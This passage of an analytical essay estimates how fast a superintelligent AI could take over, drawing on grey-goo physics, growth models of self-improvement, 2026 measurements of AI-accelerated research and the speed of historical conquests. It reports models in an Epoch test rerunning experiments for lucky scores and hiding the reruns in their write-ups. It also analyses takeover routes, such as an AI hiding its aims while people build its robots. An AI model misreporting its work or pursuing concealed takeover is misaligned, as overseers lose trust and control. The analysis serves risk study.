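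Finney also doubted Freitas's estimate of 100 MJ/kg. By Freitas's own figures, plants use about 38 MJ to fix each kilogram of carbon, so the estimate implies that advanced machines would be less efficient than plants. At 10 MJ/kg, Freitas's seven months would shrink to about three weeks. In one version of the defence Freitas describes, some 10²¹ microscopic robots inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney pointed out that much cruder goo could have destroyed the world many times over before anyone could build such a system.

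A day later, Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, used Freitas's own heat calculation to argue against him. If billions or trillions of seeds are scattered around the world before they begin to grow, no single place gets hot enough to stand out, so the first clear sign is the 4°C of global warming. Finney calculated that the goo releases 5 × 10¹⁵ watts at that point and needs 3.51 × 10¹⁷ watts, about 70 times as much, to heat the planet to the boiling point of water. That increase takes only six or seven doublings, or 10 to 12 minutes at 100 seconds each. The remaining conversion would take another three weeks, but the heat would already have killed everything.

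### How long the heating would take

Finney's ratio is slightly too high because he rounded before subtracting two nearly equal numbers. Freitas's formula gives about 10¹⁶ watts at the 4°C level, so about five doublings would be enough, which makes the objection a little stronger.

The bigger problem is that Finney assumes the temperature rises as soon as the power does, while the formula gives the temperature at which the planet would eventually settle. According to Freitas, heating the whole atmosphere by one degree takes 5 × 10²¹ joules. Heating it by 88 degrees, from 12°C to 100°C, would take 4.4 × 10²³ joules, or about two weeks at Finney's 3.51 × 10¹⁷ watts. It would actually take longer, since the oceans would absorb some of the heat and a hotter planet would radiate more of it away.

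The goo would also run out of fuel. Freitas estimates that burning all the world's biomass would release about 10²³ joules, which would warm the atmosphere by only 20 degrees. At Finney's rate, the fuel would last a little over three days. Goo that lived on biomass alone therefore couldn't heat the atmosphere to boiling, although 20 degrees of sudden warming would still be catastrophic.

Living things might die well before the air got that hot, because they would be in direct contact with the machines. Freitas notes that still air near the ground carries heat away poorly. If all the heat stayed in living matter, the power in Finney's calculation would warm that matter by 88 degrees in about 80 minutes. In practice the warming would take longer, or never happen, depending on how well the wind mixed the air around each leaf. Finney was wrong that the atmosphere would reach 100°C within minutes,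 but he could be right that most plants would have only hours to live.

The delay weakens Freitas's argument too, because it also postpones the warning. At 10¹⁶ watts, the atmosphere would take more than three weeks to warm by 4°C. From that level, goo that kept doubling every 100 seconds would reach Finney's full power within ten minutes, but the air would not be 4°C warmer until about 16 hours later. Average air temperature would therefore give no useful warning of fast goo.

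Infrared satellites could do better because they detect hot surfaces directly. Spread evenly over the Earth, 10¹⁶ watts is about 20 watts per square metre, roughly a twelfth of the heat the planet normally emits, so a satellite ought to detect it. But only five doublings would then remain. By the response-window formula, instruments a thousand times as sensitive would add ten more doublings, or 17 minutes. Freitas's case for early warning therefore works only if the goo takes much longer to double than the 100 seconds he gives.

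The fuel shortage also changes the 20-month scenario, which requires five times as much energy as all living matter contains. Freitas acknowledges that chemical energy alone might not be enough. At 10¹⁶ watts, the biomass would run out in about four months, leaving machines with a fifth of its mass. Sunlight could supply the remaining energy, but slowly. Freitas calculates that machines using rock and sunlight would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere.

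In a post about the paper on another mailing list, *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, Peter McCluskey (2000) pointed out that goo can kill living things without converting them into machines. He imagined goo that turns a tenth of the biomass into new machines and breaks up the rest. It would give off far less heat for each kilogram of life destroyed, so it could spread about ten times as fast, taking two months instead of 20. What matters to people is how fast goo could kill within the heat limit, and Freitas did not calculate that for the biosphere. McCluskey also rejected the idea that detection is the hard part, since AIDS, wildfires and military invasions have all done great damage after people had noticed them.

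### Phoenix and Drexler's revision

In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published the paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, summarised in the accompanying press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*. Drexler had earlier proposed using swarms of tiny free-floating robots that could copy themselves. The paper argues that small factories with fixed robot arms would do the same work more simply. An arm removed from such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket, and the factory could not forage because it would depend on a supply of purified materials.

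Phoenix said in the release that runaway replication would come only from "a deliberate and difficult engineering process, not an accident". He was more worried that nanofactories could make powerful, non-replicating weapons in unprecedented quantities, which could lead to an arms race or a war. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" and explained that he had sketched a worst case so that readers would consider the risks of nanotechnology along with its benefits.

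The revision makes grey goo less likely but no slower. Drexler still held that physics allows runaway replication. He argued that nobody has a reason to do the hard work of building such machines when factories are simpler and more efficient. That reasoning is persuasive for a company that wants to sell products, but it does not apply to someone who wants to destroy life, and a misaligned superintelligence could have that motive. Drexler agreed with Freitas, who had written in 2000 that goo was highly unlikely to arise by accident. An arms race, the danger Phoenix ranked first, would also move at a different pace, because it would depend on how long governments take to build and deploy weapons.

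### Whether anyone could build the machines

Scientists have disputed Drexler's ideas for decades. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* lists the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley, the physicist Richard Jones and the Royal Society among the critics, and reports Drexler's reply that they had misunderstood his work. The argument revived in 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, included nanomachines in an AI takeover scenario. A superintelligence makes microscopic machines that multiply using sunlight and air, spread unnoticed around the world, and then kill everyone at the same moment. The machines could multiply for weeks before the killing, which would take seconds. Freitas's heat limit would hardly matter, because killing people takes far fewer machines than consuming the biosphere.

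titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked at how far scientists had got with this kind of technology. The author, a pseudonymous computational physicist, describes a project that Freitas and others started in the early 2000s to build a nanofactory from diamond-like materials. The project's timeline had the first three of four steps finished by 2023. Almost everyone on the project did theory, and one experimental team, under the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, tried the first step. After ten months the team had only a few poor images of a diamond surface. It switched to silicon, where it had more success, but it never placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond.

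If such nanofactories are possible at all, titotal guesses that they are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research. Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario is a very long way off. Predictions in this field have a poor record, as titotal notes. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the speed of human research was irrelevant. He asked whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem within a few years, and put the chance of "some sort of super powerful nanofactory-like thing" at about 50%, or about 5% for one made of diamond-like material. He thought that if the work took them ten years or longer, they would probably have better ways to take over. Titotal considered it more than 95% likely that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is possible, but did not expect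 superintelligences to build one within a few years. The two disagree mainly about experiments, which require someone to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last attempt failed. Titotal expects an automated laboratory to take more than a few years to build, while Kokotajlo thinks an AI with a country's cooperation might need a year or two.

Both sets of numbers are guesses, as Kokotajlo admits. Titotal's picture of AI assistance is also out of date. In 2023 that assistance was mostly faster calculations and some help with programming, but AI systems have since become much better at theory and software. This weakens titotal's argument about thinking time, but not the argument about samples and equipment.

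A second critic, the blogger bhauth, argues from chemistry in *grey goo is unlikely* (2023). The post defines nanobots as microscopic machines that work differently from living cells and outperform them, and argues that they would lack their supposed advantages. Machines made of a rare material would soon run short of it, and even algae often grow only as fast as the supply of iron allows. At very small scales everything shakes violently and tends to stick together. Under those conditions, controlled chemical reactions require flexible molecules in water, which cells already have. A machine that avoided these constraints would use too much energy to compete with ordinary life. The blogger later wrote that learning more chemistry and biology had not changed these conclusions.

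One commenter objected that a machine can be dangerous or useful without reproducing faster than a microbe. This objection is fair if the question is whether nanomachines could kill people, but it is weaker when applied to grey goo in Drexler's sense, which has to beat living things at eating and growing. Even so, matching bacteria would be fast enough if the machines could eat anything, since 109 doublings would take a day and a half. The chemical argument is therefore most relevant to speed where it concerns food and energy, which determine whether the machines can keep doubling quickly.

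Defenders answer that life proves such machines are possible. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), points to algae, which are microscopic, run on sunlight and can double in less than a day. It argues that an intelligent engineer should be able to do much better than evolution, which can only make small changes that are useful at every step. Aircraft, for example, carry thousands of times as much as any bird. The supplement predicts that factories of the kind Drexler described would double every hour. At that rate, 109 doublings would take four and a half days.

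The algae show that self-replicating machines can exist, but they don't show how much faster or less demanding an artificial one could be. Algae have multiplied for more than a billion years without covering the planet. The supplement also cites Freitas for machines that black out the sky in less than three days while consuming the entire biosphere. But in Freitas's calculation, two days is only the time needed to block the sunlight. The machines take their carbon from the air and would need another 72 days to use it up.

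Drexler (2024) takes a position between the two camps. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that AI has removed the main obstacle on the path he proposed in 1981, because it can now design proteins, which engineers could use to build the first molecular machines. He adds that the chain of further developments "remains long" and runs through several generations of materials and devices. He thinks AI matters more than nanotechnology, since robotics and automated research alone would have broadly similar effects.

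If Drexler is right about the long chain, most of the warning would come before the first replicator existed. The replicators might multiply within hours, but developing them would take much longer and would be easier to see, since it would involve laboratories, suppliers and failed experiments. Titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project if they looked for it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to need little testing, which would remove much of that warning. But they say their case doesn't depend on nanotechnology, and the takeover scenario in their book doesn't use it. An AI that couldn't build nanomachines would have to multiply its power another way, such as with robot factories that build more robots.

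## How fast AI could gain power: growth models and the measurements of 2026

Robot factories would double far more slowly than grey goo, but an AI could also multiply its power by improving its own software or the chips it runs on. Each of these three processes speeds itself up, because better machines, or more of them, carry out the next round of improvement faster. But their limits are very different, since new software can spread to thousands of chips within hours, while a new chip factory takes years to build. How fast an AI could take over therefore depends on which of these processes it needs.

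### Software, chips and factories

AI companies improve their models partly by finding better algorithms and training methods. When AI does some of that research, each better model speeds up the development of the next one. But researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more work, so progress doesn't automatically accelerate.

Researchers at Forethought express the balance between these two effects as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table shows the time needed for ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, if the first takes a month.

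| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3 months |

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimate that r was about 1.2 in 2025, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. Their central estimate implies an explosion, but the range includes values at which progress would fade.

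The main limit on this loop is the computing power for experiments. An AI researcher may have a thousand ideas in an hour, but testing them requires chips that are also needed for other work. If experiments matter as much as thinking and the chips for them stay fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research output by only about 41%. Progress would then speed up only if r were above 2. More efficient software eases this limit by reducing the computing power some experiments need, but a large training run still takes weeks or months.

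AI can also help design better chips, but manufacturing them takes time. An advanced chip typically spends about three months in production. Building and equipping a new factory takes several years, and the most advanced factories depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A better design made in an existing factory could therefore help within a year or two, while building many new factories would take longer.

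In the third loop, robots build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations that robots need. A simple model shows why construction time matters so much here. Let p be the value of what the robots make in a year, divided by the cost of the robots and their factories. If all of it goes into new robots and factories, which take L years to build, the stock grows at a rate g given by

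g = p × e^(−gL)

and doubles every 0.69/g years.

| Construction time | Doubling time if robots repay their cost in a year | Doubling time if they repay it in five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 25 days |
| 1 year | 15 months | 5 months |
| 3 years | 2 years | 10 months |

If construction takes three years, robots ten times as productive only cut the doubling time from two years to ten months. To shorten it further, a superintelligence would have to build factories faster as well as run them better. Construction could be somewhat faster, since Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in less than a year.

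Raw materials would be a smaller problem at first. A hundred million robots weighing 70 kg each would weigh about as much as five million cars, roughly three weeks of the world's car production. But the robots would need far more precision gears, small motors and magnets than those cars contain, and new mines often take more than ten years to open. Energy would also limit growth. A solar panel takes very roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it, so an economy powered only by today's panels couldn't double much faster than that.

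### Forecasts from 2008 to 2023

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these loops on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might go from below human level to far above it in weeks or hours, which he called "FOOM". He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where the reaction died out while each generation of neutrons was smaller than the last, but sustained its own growth once each was slightly larger. He expected self-improvement either to die out or to accelerate rapidly, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate. This is close to the later argument about whether r is above 1.

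Hanson replied that intelligence consists of many separate pieces of knowledge and skill. He expected different firms to develop them and trade with one another, as they had with earlier technologies, so no single project would outgrow the rest of the world. He also expected AI to make the economy double within weeks or months, because farming and industry had each made it grow many times faster than before. The two disagreed less about how fast the world would change than about whether one AI would far surpass everyone else.

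Neither has been entirely right so far. Several companies have built leading models within months of one another, at enormous cost and with many thousands of chips. This fits Hanson's picture better than one in which a single project suddenly takes the lead. But the most useful systems are general models that write code, prove theorems and draft contracts, whereas Hanson expected progress to come from many specialised tools.

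Christiano's 2018 case for continuous growth also addressed Yudkowsky's example of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees', yet only humans have built rockets. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so it could miss large and easy gains. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and should find most such gains soon after they become available. This is a good argument against an enormous jump in one step, but steady progress could still be very fast if AI does the searching.

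Davidson turned the argument into a quantitative model in 2023, while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It measures AI progress by effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. In the model, takeoff begins when AI can do 20% of the cognitive work in the economy, weighted by its value, and ends when it can do all of it. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on software and chips and attracts more investment, which shortens the rest of the takeoff.

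The length of takeoff in the model depends heavily on the size of that gap. If the last step required 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, and effective compute grew tenfold each year, takeoff would last four years even if AI did not speed up that growth. Davidson gave about a 50% chance that takeoff would take less than three years, 25% that it would take less than one, and 10% that it would take less than three months. Nobody had measured the gap, so these odds mostly reflected his judgement about it.

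### Estimates since 2025

Forethought's later work treats the growth of AI research and the growth of industry separately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from two trends, a 2.5-fold yearly increase in the computing power available to run AI models and a tenfold yearly improvement in how efficiently they run. Together, these would let the number of AIs doing research at a given level of ability grow 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Once AI research effort roughly equalled human effort, it would quickly make up most of the total. The paper therefore forecasts a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

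The trends would have to continue past that point, and the paper predicts some slowing. It estimates that the largest training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before they meet limits such as the supply of electricity. If that growth took a decade and software improved another thousandfold in the same period, effective compute would grow ten-million-fold, or about fivefold a year, compared with more than tenfold a year before. Research that depends on slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than mathematics or computer science.

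The speed of a purely software-driven explosion is less certain. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Even that faster pace would be far slower than the hours or days that Yudkowsky once considered possible, but a legislature would have time to pass perhaps only one major law.

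Rose Hadshar and Davidson estimated the industrial doubling time in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), also for Forethought. They describe three stages:

- AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace the human workers, and robot factories reproduce themselves about once a year with current physical technology.
- Nanotechnology eventually brings replication times down to days or weeks.

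The one-year figure for robot factories agrees roughly with the model above if construction takes about a year and the robots repay their cost somewhat faster than that. It is an estimate for an economy that doesn't yet exist, in which AI has already automated all cognitive work. The shift from human to robot labour might also be slow, since the first robots would come from ordinary factories.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, published a new model in December 2025 that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, mainly because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. In the new model, whether progress accelerates without more computing power depends heavily on research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a simplified version with eight parameters in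 *Notes*, a series of informal research updates from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. His version predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's own measurements soon made the slower forecasts look doubtful. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

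The published evidence rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

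METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. The staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

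Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important claim, which is how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, and success on well-specified tasks may not carry over to running a company, an election campaign or a war.

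Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Overall capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to provide all of the extra progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

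By Forethought's figures, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software improvements multiply its effect ninefold, for a total of about 40-fold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 1,600-fold. Compute would still grow only 4.5-fold, so software would have to improve about 360-fold. At its previous rate, software would take about 2.7 years to improve that much, so it would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast.

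Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for experiments are about equally important, so with fixed compute, research output grows with the square root of labour. Software progress that is 2.7 times as fast then needs about seven times as much labour. Cotra guesses that the true figure may be about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain from internal models.

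This calculation magnifies any error in the first number. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as estimated from all developers' models, the labour gain is less than threefold. The staff's figure only weakly supports the higher estimate, because people find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For example, if the next two years' worth of progress took six months, the two after that three months, and so on, the total time would never exceed a year. But as progress speeds up, the difficulty of finding new ideas also rises faster, and the human workforce can't grow fast enough to compensate. AI's contribution must therefore keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and grow even faster to increase it.

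The result still surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. Mowshowitz puts the measured acceleration several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which AI comes close to fully automating Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's decision to expect less acceleration before full automation now looks like a mistake, at least for Anthropic.

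Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for such acceleration, which is met if progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concluded that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for acceleration, while Cotra read METR's findings as showing that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

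### Other measurements

Companies also publish how much their employees use AI, but activity is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that even so, researchers are probably more than twice as productive. A commenter on the post describes a team that can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before, which would mean that most of the extra code went into ideas that didn't work.

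*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, without any human help, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

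Employees chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate may rise because the agents are better or because people have learned which tasks suit the agents. The rate may also understate the improvement if people now hand over harder tasks. Completing half of the short tasks doesn't make research twice as fast, since someone still has to choose the tasks, check the results and wait for experiments. An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, from September, includes a similar warning that overall progress probably won't keep up with measures of activity. By then, OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

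Google DeepMind found no such acceleration in its own work. In October it published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on the model of that name. According to the news site Decrypt, the company saw no significant speed-up in AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

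A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are compatible if AI's help is keeping progress steady when the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would otherwise have slowed it. They are also compatible if the speed-up began after the October measurements, or if the interview is a less careful source than the technical report. A steady index at one company doesn't rule out an acceleration at another, but it is evidence against assuming that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

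The research organisation Epoch AI tested whether models could replace researchers altogether. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a new method for the later stages of training. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen.

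Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but 15% after adjustment for some improper gains and for its method making training slower. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and they hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups. Two newer models, which had probably seen the published method in their training data, did better but still fell short of it.

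A single task can't show how close AI is to automating research in general. The comparison was also hard, because Epoch chose a human method that had already succeeded, and many human teams starting from nothing with the same budget would have failed to match it. The misleading write-ups may be more informative, because if people have to check every result, their time remains a bottleneck however many experiments the models can run.

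Epoch's result is consistent with METR's, because a model that invents nothing can still make an inventive person much faster by writing the code, running the experiments and finding the errors. According to Bot Mutiny, METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers had seen early signs that it soon might. The 2026 evidence therefore suggests that AI has substantially accelerated work in at least one leading company, where people are still needed. The models of explosive growth describe what happens once people are no longer needed, which nobody has yet observed.

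### From capability to physical power

These measurements don't cover robots, mines or armies. If an AI became superintelligent within a week, it would still run in data centers that people power, cool and repair. This dependence is the basis of the infrastructure argument that a takeover would take months or years even after a very fast takeoff.

If an AI killed everyone on its first day, coal and gas plants would stop as soon as their fuel ran out or something broke. Solar panels and dams might keep some data centres running for longer, but their chips would fail over the following years, and no one would make new ones. Making chips requires purified silicon, specialised gases, lithography machines and thousands of other products from factories all over the world. An AI would need robots able to do all of this before it could survive without people.

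The industrial doubling time gives a rough idea of how long that would take. Going from a million capable robots to a billion requires ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, the total would be about four and a half years. The AI might need far fewer robots, since it wouldn't have to grow food or run schools. Reaching 32 million would require only five doublings, which would take a little over three years with the same speedup. Nanomachines that copied themselves within days would remove most of the delay, but only once the AI had found a way to build the first ones.

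The reply to this argument is that the AI could use existing factories, workers and institutions. People build chips and power stations for anyone who pays, and rarely know who ultimately owns the company placing the order. A superintelligence could earn money, run firms through human managers, or advise a government that wanted to industrialise before its rivals did. None of the people involved would have to want, or even suspect, an AI takeover. Hadshar and Davidson's first stage, in which AI directs human workers, would begin without any robots.

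Wartime production gives a rough idea of how fast industry can grow when people cooperate willingly. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, roughly doubling output each year. It converted car plants and hired millions of workers, and its government could direct the whole economy. A superintelligent planner might do better, but the example suggests that although human cooperation would save an AI from starting with nothing, it wouldn't by itself cut the time needed for industrial growth from years to weeks.

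More importantly, gaining control might not require much industrial growth. An AI that already managed a country's army, communications and payments could seize power with the equipment it had, then force people to keep the power stations running. It might control human workers within days, even if it would need years to replace them. The infrastructure argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt a sudden extinction, but a much weaker reason to doubt a sudden loss of control.

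While an AI depends on human workers, people can resist it by refusing to work or cutting the power. They would first have to recognise the danger, agree on it, and accept the loss of systems they also rely on. An AI that concealed its aims until it had enough robots could receive human help throughout construction. If building the factories took three years, people could have acted at any point in that time, but the response window would begin only when they understood what the factories were for.

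## How fast empires have conquered, from the Mongols to Nazi Germany

Human conquerors have also relied on people who did not share their aims, such as hired soldiers, local officials and taxpayers. Most large empires took decades to establish. A few conquerors gained control in only two or three years, usually because they recruited or captured existing organisations instead of building their own.

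### How long empires take to grow

The political scientist Rein Taagepera began measuring the areas of states in historical atlases in the 1960s. In *Size and duration of empires*, Taagepera (1978) reported that the areas of the Roman, Ottoman, Russian and American empires, plotted against time, closely followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off at a maximum. Bacterial colonies grow in the same way under steady conditions.

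The start and end of such a curve are too gradual to date, so Taagepera uses the rise time, which is the time an empire takes to grow from 20% to 80% of its maximum stable area. Over that period, the ratio of land the empire holds to land it has yet to take rises from 1:4 to 4:1, a sixteenfold increase, or four doublings. A quarter of the rise time is therefore a doubling time like the one in the response-window formula, except that it uses the empire's share of its maximum area rather than its share of the world.

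The most recent data come from Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), whose *Empires* lists the maximum areas, durations and rise times of 98 major empires of the last 5,000 years. Duration is the time an empire spent above half its maximum area. *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, another chapter of the same book, reports that the largest empires tended to last 180 years. The figure drops to 100 years when lesser but still major states are included. The median ratio of duration to rise time is 2.5, with huge variation. Dividing the durations by 2.5 suggests a typical rise time of very roughly 40 to 70 years, or one doubling every 10 to 18 years.

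The next table shows how widely rise times vary. It uses the areas of states since AD 600 given in Taagepera (1997), *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*. The rise time for Russia is his own figure and the longest he found. The others are approximate because they assume that area changed at a steady rate between his dates.

| Empire | Largest area (million km²) | Rise time | Doubling time |
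|---|---|---|---|
| Inca | 2.0 | 20 years | 5 years |
| Mongol | 24 | 40 years | 10 years |
| Aztec | 0.2 | 50 years | 13 years |
| Islamic Caliphate | 11 | 65 years | 16 years |
| British | 36 | 105 years | 26 years |
| Russian | 23 | 235 years | 59 years |

Taagepera found a weak tendency for empires that grew more slowly to last longer. On average, an empire's duration in years was about 25 times the square root of its rise time, which gives 125 years for a rise of 25 years and 250 years for a rise of 100. He distrusts most rise times of 20 years or less, partly because several of those empires were nearly continuations of older states under new rulers. Even so, a new ruler who takes over a working state gains control faster than one who has to build it.

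Marchetti and Ausubel, in *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*, fitted logistic curves to 20 empires, mostly using Taagepera's areas, and measured the time each took to grow from 10% to 90% of its maximum. Their results range from 10 years for the Seljuk Turks to 220 for Russia. The Seljuk figure looks too short, because by Taagepera's areas the Seljuks held almost half of their eventual territory in 1037 and still less than 90% of it in 1055. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, estimated the sizes of 168 empires by counting the modern countries within their borders, and found that the main growth took a little under a century.

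### How far to trust the atlases

The Book and Sword blog post *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* warns that many of the areas in those lists come from atlases that are now more than fifty years old. The lists include a vast empire of the Medes in the sixth century BC, which most specialists have since concluded never existed. They give the Persian empire that followed an area of 5.5 million square kilometres, but the blogger got 6.9 million by adding up the areas of the modern countries it had covered. In a follow-up, *A Correction on Lists of Empires*, the blogger compared several disputed areas with later estimates. Most differed by about 50%, but one empire's estimated area had tripled and another's had fallen by six-sevenths. Taagepera had expected errors of about 10%.

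These errors affect rise times less than sizes. If an atlas overstates an empire's area by 50% at every date, the empire still passes 20% and 80% of its maximum in the same years. Wrong dates distort rise times more, and so do mistakes about what existed before the conquest. If the Medes had already united Iran, the Persian king Cyrus took over an existing empire. Otherwise, he built a new one from many separate peoples in about the same time.

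Area is also a poor measure of power. Much of the Mongol empire was steppe, and much of the British empire was Australian desert and Canadian tundra. Around the year 800, China's Tang dynasty ruled about 50 million people, while the Caliphate, which covered much more land, ruled about 34 million. The lists also leave out would-be conquerors who never built a large state, so they show how long successful conquests take but not how often conquest succeeds.

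No empire has come close to ruling the world. The British Empire, the largest ever, covered 24% of the world's dry land, according to *Engineer Empires (From 1800 Onward)* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024). In 1997, Taagepera extended the long-run trend towards fewer and larger states to project a single world state around the year 4000. The new book moves the date to 4616, as the political scientist Gleditsch notes in a review. A forecast that shifts by six centuries in 27 years isn't a useful guide to AI, but it shows how far a world takeover within decades would depart from past experience. Gleditsch also says the book lacks a discussion of the norm against territorial conquest since 1945. Apart from a few mergers, no large state has gained much territory since then. An AI that took control of governments from within would not have to move a border, so its conquest wouldn't show up in data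 like these.

### Germany, 1938 to 1942

Germany expanded far faster than any empire in the table. Its main conquests were these:

| Date | Territory | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| March 1938 | Austria | Two days, without fighting |
| October 1938 | Sudetenland, the border regions of Czechoslovakia | Ten days, under the Munich Agreement |
| March 1939 | The rest of the Czech lands | About two days, almost without fighting |
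| September–October 1939 | Western and central Poland | Five weeks |
| April–June 1940 | Denmark and Norway | Hours for Denmark, two months for Norway |
| May–June 1940 | The Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and northern and western France | Six weeks |
| April–June 1941 | Yugoslavia and Greece, with Italy and other allies | Eight weeks |
| June 1941–November 1942 | The western Soviet Union, as far as Stalingrad and the Caucasus | 17 months, without victory |

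At its peak, Germany controlled about 3.3 million square kilometres and 238 million people, according to commonly quoted figures. That was about 2.5% of the world's land and a tenth of its population at the time, though the totals depend on how one counts puppet states and land behind a moving front.

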